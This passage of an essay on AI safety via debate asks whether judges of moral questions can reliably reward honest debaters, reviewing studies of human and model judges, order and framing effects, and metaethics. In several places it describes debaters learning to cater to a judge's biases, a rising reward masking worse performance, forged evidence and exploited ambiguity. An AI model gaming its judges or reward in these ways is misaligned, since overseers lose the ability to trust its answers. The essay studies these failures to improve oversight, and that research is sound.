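The researchers also tested the suggestion that several judges might correct each other's biases. They grouped the answers of participants who had read the same debate into threes and counted the majority answer as each group's verdict. The members of these 72 groups never met. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident participants, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

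These are the best human results in the study, but most of the improvement came from reading the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individuals were already right 59% of the time after reading it, so voting added perhaps four to seven percentage points.

The make-up of the group mattered much more. Accuracy by simple majority rose from 67% to 83% in groups where most people began with the true general belief. It rose from 19% to 42% in groups where most began with the false one, so those groups were still usually wrong. We would expect this from Condorcet's theorem. A developer who recruits judges with varied views can benefit from voting, but voting can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

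Discussing the question didn't make people more accurate. The 127 people who discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward, although their confidence rose. The 105 people who discussed it with two language models improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could be due to chance.

### When the judge is a model

Models would give most of the verdicts in training, and the October 2026 study's results for model judges are much less encouraging. On their own, the stronger models already answered most questions correctly. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models showed no reliable change.

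To imitate people with mistaken priors, the researchers instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table gives each judge's accuracy on the specific questions before and after the debate.

| Judge | Told to hold the true belief | Told to hold the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
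| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |

Debate made GPT-5.2 judges more accurate when they began with the true belief and less accurate when they began with the false one, which is the amplifying effect that *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had described. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy changed less, but it moved in the same directions in every experiment that used a panel of Claude judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o responded more like the human participants, becoming more accurate after debate whichever belief they started with.

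Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those with the false belief. The judges seem to have deferred to the consultant. When two debaters disagreed, Claude could instead side with the one whose position matched its instructions. So although debate relies on an opponent to expose falsehoods, that opponent can also give a biased judge arguments for what it already believes.

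The judges were models instructed to hold these beliefs, so a judge that keeps to them isn't necessarily biased in the way a person might be. Their instructions were to answer authentically from their assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that some models may simply have resolved this conflict differently from others.

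The smaller open models' verdicts depended heavily on which argument came first. When told to hold the true belief, Gemma-3-4B was right 72% of the time if the correct side's argument came first and 20% if it came second. Debaters trained against such a judge would learn little about the question from its verdicts.

Claude's confidence was also a poor guide to whether its verdict was right, unlike that of human judges. Among people who read a debate in the main group or the human discussion group, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% for those who reported a confidence of at least 75. Claude's confidence was about 10 points higher when its verdict agreed with the belief it was instructed to hold, but only 3.5 points higher when its verdict was right. If a developer based the reward on this judge's confidence, a debater would gain mostly by agreeing with the judge's belief.

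Using panels of models as judges didn't solve the problem. The researchers assembled panels of three and seven copies of Claude instructed to hold different beliefs. The larger panels were not reliably better or worse, and requiring three judges to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority. They changed their answers 25% of the time when the panel could disagree and 54% of the time when it had to reach consensus, compared with 8% and 5% for judges in the majority.

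In these panels, judges who started in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted it. The pattern reversed when the judges were different models with different personal characteristics. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in the diverse panels of seven but fell slightly in panels of identical judges. Making a panel more diverse therefore seems more useful than making it larger, though the researchers can't say whether the different models or the different characteristics were responsible.

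### From factual beliefs to moral ones

The October 2026 study shows that arguments can overcome some mistaken priors, at least in people, but not that debaters trained on verdicts will try to overcome them. The debaters couldn't choose their answers and didn't know what the judge believed, so they couldn't cater to the judge as the models in the 2025 study did. They were also already-trained models that were only prompted to debate. If thousands of debates had taught them that most people doubt some true claim, they might have argued differently.

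Participants in the experiment also had weak priors. The researchers chose unfamiliar subjects, partly because people are more inclined to favour evidence for their existing beliefs on subjects they know well. Before the debate, participants' average confidence was only 58 out of 100. Those who were less confident at the start seemed to benefit more, by about four or five percentage points, although this difference could be due to chance. Most people have thought about promises, and many have been hurt by a broken one, so they have more reason to resist a good argument about promises than one about 1970s aviation policy, which they may never have considered.

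The study by Rahman and colleagues is more relevant, because beliefs about vaccines or the climate can be strong and closely tied to a person's politics. But those beliefs are still factual, and a debater can often correct them by supplying a fact. In the aviation debate, for example, the honest side could say that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Anyone who accepts this has to give up the belief that nobody ever built a working supersonic airliner.

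Some moral priors depend on facts in the same way. If a judge opposes giving the drug to the five only because she thinks they will probably die anyway, Alice can show her their prognosis. But if the judge already knows all the facts and thinks the hospital must keep its word, Alice has no fact like Concorde's first flight that would settle the disagreement. She can only offer comparisons and point out implications, though these may be good reasons to reconsider.

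The researchers say they left out moral and political questions because people's strongest priors are often about subjects with no agreed answer. They could have measured whether debate changed people's minds about such questions, but a change wouldn't necessarily have meant better judgement. They plan a separate study with other measures, such as bias and fairness.

If a debate about the hospital moved 19 people toward keeping the promise and 4 away from it, the same proportions as in the main debate group, nobody could say which of them the debate had corrected.

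## What does a judge lack when the question is moral?

A judge who changes her mind about supersonic airliners can look up Concorde afterwards to check her new view, but she has no similar way to check a change of mind about the promised drug. Without such a check, neither debater can prove the other wrong during the debate, and the developer can't find out afterwards what the reward is training the debaters to do.

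### Evidence that nobody can fake

The cat-or-dog game shows how much a judge can learn from one piece of hard evidence. Suppose the hidden picture is of a cat. Alice says the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to invent something about those spots too, and eventually he will disagree with Alice about the colour of one pixel, which she can reveal.

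The judge can often believe a claim without checking it herself. If Alice lied about a colour, Bob could reveal that pixel and win, so the judge can believe her whenever he doesn't. Irving and colleagues conclude that limiting each debater to one pixel isn't a serious restriction. The pixel that a debater could reveal also makes its other claims about the picture credible. The verified quotations in the story experiments and the final primality test in the counting game work in much the same way.

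Debate can't work without some evidence the judge can check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a coin flip that both debaters see but the judge doesn't. If Alice says heads and Bob says tails, nothing either of them adds will help the judge decide who is right.

The hospital debate came down to Alice's claim that saving five lives justifies wronging one person in this way. She can't reveal anything that would prove it, so she can only ask the judge to think about it. The judge's intuition then settles the debate, as the pixel does in the other game. But intuitions can differ between judges, and they may shift if Bob speaks first or tells a moving story, whereas a pixel's colour stays the same. A debater who lies about a pixel also knows that the judge will catch the lie when the pixel is revealed. Bob can't be sure that the judge's intuition will count against a bad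 moral claim, and he may be able to influence that intuition before the judge consults it. He therefore has less reason to abandon such a claim than a false claim about a picture.

The difference between moral questions and others is one of degree. A judge of a debate about a short story may have to decide what a character meant by a remark, which no quotation will settle. Some moral claims, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun, are as firm as the value of a pixel in an image, but nobody needs to debate them. The moral questions that are hard enough to debate are often hard because people disagree about the basic claims on which the arguments rest.

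### When is it enough to be right?

Psychologists who study groups make a similar distinction. In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis argued that problems differ in how well a person with the right answer can demonstrate it to others. They gave four conditions for a fully demonstrable answer. The group must share some system for settling the question, such as arithmetic, and must have enough information to apply it. The members who don't have the answer must know enough to recognise it. Finally, the member who has it must have the ability, willingness and time to explain it.

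Intellective tasks have demonstrable answers, and mathematics problems are the clearest case. If one member of a group solves the problem, the others will usually see that the solution works and adopt it. On judgemental tasks, which concern matters such as taste, aesthetics or ethics, no one can demonstrate that an answer is correct, and the group tends to adopt whatever most members favoured at the start.

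Debate needs questions of the first kind, where an honest debater can win by showing that it is right, even if its opponent disagrees and the judge leans the other way. The hospital question fails the first of the four conditions. Alice and Bob may both explain themselves very well, and the judge may be intelligent and well informed, but the three share no procedure for working out how much weight a promise has.

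The conditions can also fail on factual questions. In the October 2026 study of mistaken beliefs, people who discussed a question after reading a debate became more confident but no more accurate, although every question had an answer. Perhaps those who were right couldn't prove it to the others. So the distinction between intellective and judgemental tasks doesn't exactly match the distinction between facts and values.

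Some moral questions are also closer to the intellective end than others. Suppose the hospital's code of conduct says that staff may withdraw a written commitment only with the patient's consent. Any member of the ethics committee who finds that sentence can demonstrate that the answer under the code is no. The sentence won't help if the committee also wonders whether the code is a good one.

If most moral questions have no answer that can be shown to be correct, a panel of judges will often settle on the view that most of its members held at the start. A debater rewarded by the panel's verdict then does best by predicting the majority view and arguing for it. On a mathematics problem, the same debater would do best by finding the solution, because showing that an answer is correct can change the majority's mind.

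### What the developer can't measure

The Google DeepMind team needed its answer key to see that a debater without an opponent was getting worse while its reward rose. On moral questions, with no answer key, a developer would have seen only the rising reward and probably thought training was going well.

The developer also couldn't check whether the judge was calibrated. A calibrated judge is right 70% of the time when she is 70% confident, for example. Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they find out the next day whether it rained, but a judge who is 70% sure that the hospital must keep its promise never finds out whether she was right.

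It's tempting to measure agreement between judges instead, since that needs no key. But agreement is a poor substitute. Suppose two judges consider questions with two possible answers, each is right with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent. They agree with probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2.$$

The judges agree 82% of the time whether $a=0.9$ or $a=0.1$, so a developer who observes 82% agreement can't tell whether they are right 90% of the time or only 10%. The second possibility is a real one on moral questions where most people share the same bias, though we would dismiss it on most subjects. And if the judges make the same mistakes, they can agree every time and still be wrong on half of the questions.

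Another option is to keep testing the judge on questions with known answers. If the judge starts to accept bad mathematics, something has clearly gone wrong. But a judge who is still good at mathematics might have become easy to fool on moral questions about promises. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists as an open question whether judging ability carries over from one subject to another, and says that if it doesn't, we can have little confidence in debate on new kinds of question.

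Irving and colleagues noticed a related gap in their own proposal. They want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard, provided the debater can defend that claim against its opponent. For example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob could reply by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues say we would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, because debate would become useless, but we might not notice if a debater gave a confident answer when it should have pleaded ignorance. This is a serious limitation on the hospital question, where "it can't be settled" may be the best answer available. Protocols that tolerate a limited share of judging errors have a similar problem, since nobody can measure that share.

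### Philosophers and the order of the cases

If ordinary people are unreliable judges of moral arguments, a developer might instead hire moral philosophers, who have years of practice and have already seen most of the standard examples.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics on pairs of hypothetical cases. In the most famous pair, from the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, someone can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Other pairs compared snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with not offering them your own, or a drunk driver who kills someone with one who gets home safely. Some people saw the cases in one order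 and some in the other.

The order of the cases changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. For instance, people were more likely to rate the two trolley cases as equivalent if they read the footbridge case first. Opinions about the switch case changed more than opinions about the footbridge case.

The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. This evidence is less solid, because the order affected philosophers' views of only two of the three principles and non-philosophers' views of only the third. The result is still worrying for debate, because when Bob runs out of examples he will appeal to a principle, and the judge's opinion of it may depend on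 which example Bob used first.

The follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested expertise under favourable conditions. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They rated two trolley-style cases from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". They also chose between two programs for responding to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One program would save 200 people. The other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saved nobody. Other participants read the same choice described by how many people would die. In earlier research, people tended to take the safe option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when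 they read about deaths.

The researchers asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They also chose very well-known cases, so that an expert who read the first case might guess what was coming next.

Order and wording substantially affected the philosophers' judgments, at least as much as they affected the comparison group's. The effects were just as large among people who had reflected, who already knew the examples, who said they had held a stable opinion before the study, or who claimed expertise on these issues. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post at Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the findings.

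The participants were rating cases on their own, though, with nobody to object. In a debate, Alice could tell the judge that Bob had deliberately opened with the footbridge, and that might counter the effect of the order better than 15 seconds of private reflection. The results count against the idea that a developer could solve the problem by hiring experts as judges, but they don't mean that philosophers' judgements are mostly arbitrary. A judgement can shift with the order of the cases and still depend mainly on their content.

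Judges of factual questions can be swayed this way too. Which accuser spoke first may have influenced readers of the detective stories, and it strongly influenced some small models. But when the question is factual, researchers can measure how many wrong answers the effect causes and then look for judges or formats that do better.

### Moral advice from chatbots

Models will give most of the verdicts in training, so their stability matters even more than philosophers'. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked an early version of ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for this and sometimes against. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of its replies and asked them about a trolley case. People tended to side with the reply they had read, even when they knew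 a chatbot had written it. About 80% nevertheless said they would have given the same answer without reading it.

That chatbot is long out of date, and each person read only one side. Still, the study suggests that people may not notice how much an argument has moved them, so a developer can't rely on asking judges whether a debater influenced them unfairly.

Two later studies used real disputes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault in 2,939 posts. The possible verdicts were the narrator, the other party, both, neither, or too little information to decide. The researchers then changed how a post told its story, or how they put the question, while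 trying to keep the conflict the same.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (asking the same model again) | 8.3% |
| Small irrelevant edits | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the model | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Removing the list of verdicts and letting the model reply freely | 55.0% |

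The small edits made no more difference than asking the same question twice. Retelling the story from another point of view changed about a quarter of the verdicts, and so did moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions.

The figures for the last three changes come from a sample of 100 posts that gave equal weight to four of the verdicts. The sample therefore had more doubtful cases than the full collection, where the other party was usually to blame, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for typical posts. The 55% is also rough, because another model had to sort the free replies into verdicts, and two human reviewers who sorted a sample agreed on only 66%. But the models blamed the narrator alone far less often when they could reply as they liked, in 9% of cases compared with 38% under the standard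 format. Their free replies mostly offered sympathy and practical advice.

The remarks meant to sway the model sometimes backfired. One man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious, and he asked whether he was wrong to do so. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him.

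Some of these changes may be reasonable. A man who is sure of himself after upsetting his girlfriend gives us a little evidence about how he behaves, and a reader may rightly be more suspicious of a story told by someone with an interest in it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge this about the added remarks. It is much harder to see why the position of the instructions should matter. Changes of format still altered 19.4% of the verdicts given by models built to reason at length before answering.

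On these figures, the format a developer chooses for the judge will decide a fair number of verdicts. With a mathematical judge, the developer could test several formats and keep the one that gives the most right answers. No such test exists for a moral judge, so the debaters will learn to please whichever judge the developer happened to set up.

### Models debating everyday dilemmas

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate the 1,000 posts that most divided the forum's commenters. There was no separate judge and no reward. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each gave a verdict with an explanation, read the others' responses, and continued until they agreed or had completed four rounds. Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to make finding the correct verdict their first priority and not to change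 their minds merely to reach agreement.

In one format, where both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 seemed hard to persuade. It revised its first verdict in 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of debates with Gemini, while the other two models revised theirs in 28–41% of debates.

In the other format, the models took turns, and going second seems to have made GPT-4.1 more likely to agree and Claude less likely. When they answered at the same time, the two models gave the same first verdict on 66% of posts. They agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, but only about 40% of the time when Claude answered after GPT-4.1.

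To separate these influences, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model in which each possible verdict $v$ on dilemma $d$ gets a score from model $m$:

$$\theta_{mv}+\phi_{dv}+\alpha_m R_v+\beta_m P_v+\gamma_m W_v.$$

The verdict with the highest score is the most likely one. $\theta_{mv}$ is the model's general tendency to give that verdict, and $\phi_{dv}$ is how strongly the dilemma itself favors it. $R_v$ is 1 if the model gave the same verdict in the last round and 0 otherwise. $P_v$ counts how often the verdict came up in earlier rounds, and $W_v$ counts how many models have already given it in the current round. Only $\phi_{dv}$ depends on what the people in the dilemma did.

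For GPT-4.1, having given a verdict in the previous round multiplied the odds of giving it again by about 8.3, and each other model that had just given that verdict in the same round multiplied the odds by 9.2. The corresponding figures were 2.8 and 5.2 for Gemini, and 4.4 and 1.03 for Claude, so the other models' verdicts in the same round had almost no effect on Claude's odds.

It can be sensible to follow an earlier speaker who has given a good explanation, and this statistical model includes only the verdicts, not the reasons for them. But when GPT-4.1 and its partner answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 also read its partner's explanations, and they almost never changed its mind. The difference seems to be whether it had already committed to a verdict. A model used as a judge could easily behave the same way, sticking to its first impression if the developer asks for a verdict before the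 debate and giving in to the debaters otherwise.

The researchers ran each experiment only once, on posts chosen because people disagreed about them, and with models that newer ones have since replaced. They also didn't study systems with a separate judge, which they say are common in practice. Still, the experiment shows that a group of models can reach a moral consensus for reasons that have little to do with the dilemma. When all three models took turns, they agreed on virtually every post, even though these were the posts people disagreed about most.

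### Which argument gets people to give?

A competition run by Schwitzgebel and Cushman is the nearest human equivalent to rewarding moral arguments by their effect. Earlier work in Schwitzgebel's laboratory had suggested that philosophical arguments do little to make people give to charity, while moving stories do more. In 2019 they offered $1,000, split equally between the winner and a charity of the winner's choice, for the argument that raised the most money. They gave the best entries to participants, who then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to donate. A control group read a passage unrelated to charity.

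The philosophers Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer won. They describe trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds children in poor countries, and say that a $25 donation can prevent someone from going blind. They then ask how much readers would pay to save their own child's sight. They say that most would pay $25,000 or more if they could, and that another child's suffering surely matters more than a thousandth as much as that of one's own child. Readers of this argument gave about $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 in the control group.

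Many people would call this a good argument. It has a factual premise that anyone can investigate, a moral premise that is very hard to reject, and a conclusion that follows fairly well from the two. But the donations don't establish any of that. Readers might have given because they followed the reasoning, or because they were thinking about a blind child. If the true cost had been $250, the argument would still have won the prize with its figure of $25. And since the organisers wanted arguments for giving, nobody could argue that readers should keep the money or give it to their neighbours.

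A debate would improve on this in some ways. An opponent could challenge the $25 figure, and the judge could look it up. An opponent could also argue that the comparison with the reader's own child is unfair, because parents have special duties to their children. The judge would then have to decide how much those duties matter, and a verdict for either side would be evidence of what persuaded the judge, just as the donations were evidence of what persuaded the donors.

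### Splitting the hospital question

Most moral disputes include many claims that aren't moral. The hospital question includes factual claims about medicine and about what the hospital said, as well as moral claims about how much a promise matters.

| Claim | What a debater can show | What is left to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who will survive, with and without the drug | Medical records and results from similar patients | How far the figures apply to these six people |
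| What the hospital promised | The letter and the patient's reply | Whether everyone understood an exception for emergencies |
| How much the promise weighs against lives | Comparisons with other promises | The answer itself |

The evidence from factual debates applies best to the first row. A developer could build an answer key for claims like the one in that row by asking about past patients whose outcomes are known. Most of the evidence also applies to the second row, because the letter works like a verified quotation. Deciding whether the letter allowed for emergencies takes some interpretation, but the hospital could ask other patients how they would have read it.

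A rough formula shows what the facts can settle. Suppose a judge thinks the hospital may break its promise if doing so saves more than $w$ extra lives on average. Let the drug raise each of the five patients' chances of survival from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and the promised patient's from $t_0$ to $t_1$. The judge then sides with Alice if

$$5(s_1-s_0)-(t_1-t_0)>w.$$

Suppose the drug raises the five patients' chances from 40% to 90% and the promised patient's from 20% to 90%. The left side is $2.5-0.7=1.8$. If Bob then shows that another treatment already gives the five an 80% chance, the left side falls to $0.5-0.7=-0.2$, so breaking the promise would save fewer lives on average than keeping it. Bob wins whether the judge gives the promise some weight or none, so nobody has to decide what $w$ is.

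Suppose instead Alice shows that without the drug the five will certainly die. The left side rises to $4.5-0.7=3.8$. This changes the verdict of a judge whose $w$ is 3, but not that of a judge whose $w$ is 1, who already agreed with her, or one whose $w$ is 10, who will still keep the promise.

The formula also makes the moral assumption that a promise can be traded against lives at some rate. Some people think a promise rules out certain reasons altogether, so that the hospital shouldn't count lives once it has given its word. They would object to the formula whatever the numbers were.

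In practice, facts and values are harder to separate than this. If Bob says that the hospital would be "abandoning" its patient, that word both describes what would happen and condemns it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes the related point that, in machine learning, even a simple rule about how to treat people depends on recognising the facts it refers to. A rule that mentions gender, for example, needs a system that can identify gender, and several commercial systems misidentified the gender of 1% of white men but up to 34% of black women. A judge with excellent values could likewise wrong the patient by failing to notice that he had relied on the promise.

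Even so, the split is useful because debate can probably make the factual parts of a moral verdict more reliable. But a good debate also moves toward whatever the two sides still disagree about. If Alice and Bob learn that the judge catches false statistics, they will argue about $w$ instead. The reward would then increasingly depend on the part of the question where nothing can catch them. No experiment has tested this, but it follows from the same incentive that makes debate work for facts.

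Disagreements about $w$ may last. The same paper cites work by Graham and colleagues arguing that people's political views differ because they weigh the same basic moral considerations differently. The paper suggests similar research could help predict where people will still disagree after careful thought.

### What can a judge check without an answer key?

A moral claim can still fail in front of a judge. Suppose Alice says that five lives always outweigh a promise. Bob replies that, by that principle, a surgeon who had promised not to take a patient's healthy organs could take them to save five other people. If the judge finds this appalling, Alice has to drop "always" and find a narrower principle. The judge can see that Alice's argument fails without knowing the answer to the hospital question.

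Moral debaters can catch each other in contradictions and point out consequences the judge hadn't thought of. A judge may even be able to check an argument's logic without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of mathematics, in which a conclusion about "functors" follows from three premises about them. Someone who has never heard of a functor can still see that a debater who accepts the premises can't reject the conclusion. Irving and colleagues aren't sure how well people do this in practice, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

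A judge can catch a lie by seeing that it contradicts an agreed fact, even when nobody can look up the answer to the question. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the informal expert debate that every judge got right was about how fast a quantum computer could solve a certain kind of logic problem, which has no proven answer. The dishonest expert described a method in some detail. The honest expert quoted a single sentence from Wikipedia, which says that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, and showed that the numbers in the method didn't.

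In a moral debate, one of the judge's firm beliefs could take the place of the sentence from Wikipedia. But Alice can ask the judge to reconsider a moral belief, whereas the dishonest expert couldn't ask the judge to reconsider whether probabilities add up to one. Suppose the judge thinks that the hospital may break its promise and that the surgeon may not. If Bob persuades her that the two cases are alike, she has to give up one of these opinions to be consistent, but she could give up either.

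The experiments on philosophers suggest that the order of the cases may affect the choice. People who judged the footbridge case first were more likely to judge the switch case the same way. They may have been trying to be consistent, but they ended up with different opinions from people who saw the switch case first. If Bob opens with the surgeon, the judge may adjust her view of the hospital to match her verdict on the surgeon. If Alice opens with someone who breaks a lunch appointment to save a drowning child, the judge may reach the opposite view of the hospital and be just as consistent.

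Researchers can nevertheless use consistency to measure some moral errors, as the experiment with names on résumés did for hiring. Suppose a judge sees each question in two forms that differ only in ways that can't matter, and gives different verdicts in a share $f$ of cases. If each question has one right verdict, at least one of the two must be wrong whenever they differ. The judge's average error rate over the two forms is therefore at least

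$$\frac{f}{2}.$$

Moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5% of the verdicts on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's unaltered posts. If each dispute has one right verdict, the models were wrong at least 11% of the time on average. We can calculate this minimum without knowing any of the right verdicts. The same calculation would work for the disease that kills 600 of 800 people or spares 200, since both phrases describe the same outcome.

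The calculation gives only a minimum, which is zero for a perfectly consistent judge. A judge who always gave the drug to the larger group, or one who always kept the promise, would pass the test every time, however anyone described the case.

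## If moral truth depends on judgement, can the verdict still be wrong?

A judge who always gives the drug to the larger group, and never contradicts herself, might still be wrong. But to say so, we need a standard other than the judge's own opinions. We also need one to object that verdict-based reward favours persuasion over correctness, because if the judge's agreement were enough to make a moral answer correct, a debater could make its answer correct by persuading her. Whether such a standard exists is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

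### What kind of thing is the verdict?

Moral realists hold that moral facts exist objectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever we think, though its price depends on us. We could all be wrong about what it is made of. If moral facts are like the diamond's composition, the verdict is evidence about them, and every judge in the world could be wrong about the hospital. A debater misleads the judge by giving her bad evidence about those facts. It can also lead her to a false verdict without meaning to, by arguing well from a moral premise that she and everyone else wrongly accept.

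Realism doesn't guarantee that anyone can discover moral facts, so a realist can say clearly what is wrong with rewarding persuasion but has no special way to measure how much harm it does. People also seem unwilling to defer to experts on moral questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as possible evidence against realism. A doctor who would accept a trained model's answer about a dose might not accept an unexplained "no" when asking whether it is okay to break a promise.

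On another family of views, a moral answer is right for a person if she would accept it after suitable reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines alignment in roughly this way, with the right answer being the one a person would give if someone had pointed out her biases and she had access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. The paper calls this "reflective equilibrium", a term philosophers use for when a person's principles and her opinions about particular cases no longer conflict. The paper leaves open whether some actions are also good in a universal sense, because nobody can currently train an AI system on that.

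If the right moral answer is the one a judge would reach after years of thought, her verdict after a ten-minute debate is in effect a guess at that answer. A debater misleads her by moving her further from it.

However, the judge's reflection may not lead to a single answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* doubts that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and cites Sugden's warning against imagining a perfectly rational person inside an error-prone shell. If there is no such person, removing the errors might not leave a definite set of values. Suppose the judge would settle on keeping the promise if she heard about the surgeon first, but on breaking it if she heard about the lunch appointment first. If no amount of further thought would change either conclusion, she has two equilibria. We could say that neither verdict is wrong, or that one order of reflection is better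 than the other, but the second would require another value judgement.

Simple subjectivists hold that someone who makes a moral judgement is reporting her own attitude, so "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". The judge's verdict is then true if it matches her attitude, and she can be wrong only if she misreads what she feels. If Bob changes her attitude with a moving story, her old and new verdicts were both true when she gave them. He could mislead her about morality only by getting her to misdescribe her attitude, perhaps by making her ashamed to admit that she would break the promise.

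This almost fully answers the complaint about persuasion, but it also makes the trained model much less useful. A doctor who asks whether the hospital may break its promise and is told "no" learns at best that the judges used in training disapproved of breaking it. On the subjectivist's view, she was asking about her own attitude, which the model's answer doesn't report.

Relativism is easy to confuse with subjectivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral subjectivism versus moral relativism* describes relativism as the view that a moral claim is true only relative to some individual or group, so "stealing is wrong" might be true when John says it and false when Jenny does. A relativist needn't think that morality depends on attitudes, and could believe instead that the universe itself assigns different duties to different castes.

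For a cultural relativist, the verdict is evidence about what a group's standards imply. It can be wrong because a judge can misread her own group's standards, just as a lawyer can misread the law. Alice would mislead the judge if she took the commercial rule that a firm may break a contract and pay damages, and presented it as a rule for hospitals. The developer would have to say whose standards count before anyone could score the verdict.

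Expressivists think that a moral judgement expresses an attitude rather than reporting one. In A.J. Ayer's early version, saying that stealing money is wrong is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. On this view, a verdict can't be true or false, but it can still rest on a false belief about what the hospital did or fit badly with the judge's other attitudes. A debater who causes either problem has misled the judge.

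Expressivists have more trouble explaining how a moral argument can be valid. Bob might argue, "If breaking this promise is wrong, then ordering a nurse to break it is wrong too." He isn't expressing disapproval of breaking the promise, yet his sentence works in an argument just as a factual one would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a major challenge to Ayer's view, perhaps an insurmountable one. It matters for debate because moral debaters mostly draw conclusions from moral premises.

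Error theory holds that moral judgements are meant to state truths but never do, much as an atheist thinks of claims about God. If it is right, any verdict that the hospital would be acting wrongly is untrue, and no change to the debaters' reward could fix that.

### Faults that survive the disagreement

Much of the complaint about persuasion doesn't depend on which of these views is right. Most of them can explain why something has gone wrong if Bob wins by forging the patient's letter, if the judge gives opposite verdicts on two cases she considers alike, or if her verdict depends on who speaks first.

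| View | Bob forged the letter | Opposite verdicts on like cases | Verdict depends on who speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | She judged a case that never happened | At least one is false | One of the two possible verdicts is false |
| Suitable reflection | She would reconsider if she knew | More thought would make her give one up | She hasn't reflected enough, or has no single answer to reach |
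| Simple subjectivism | Her report of her attitude is still true | Both reports can be true | Each report is true when she makes it |
| Relativism | She applied her group's standards to the wrong facts | The standards are unlikely to support both | At least one misapplies the standards |
| Expressivism | Her attitude rests on a false belief | Her attitudes don't fit together | Her attitude depends on something she thinks irrelevant |

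Simple subjectivism is the exception. A judge who learned that Bob had forged the letter would probably be angry with him and change her verdict. A subjectivist can describe her reaction but can't say that her original verdict was false, which is a good reason to prefer a view based on reflection. A subjectivist would also reject the minimum error rate that researchers can calculate from inconsistent verdicts, since the calculation assumes that each question has one right verdict.

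A judge who sees a forged letter may still reach the right verdict by luck. But rewarding Bob for the verdict will teach him to forge letters whenever that works, and no view of moral truth gives a reason to want that.

Ambiguity can also mislead judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe enough to help with AI research. In an online version of the sketch, UK AISI warns that a debater could use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument. Judges who see only the small claims at the end might not notice.

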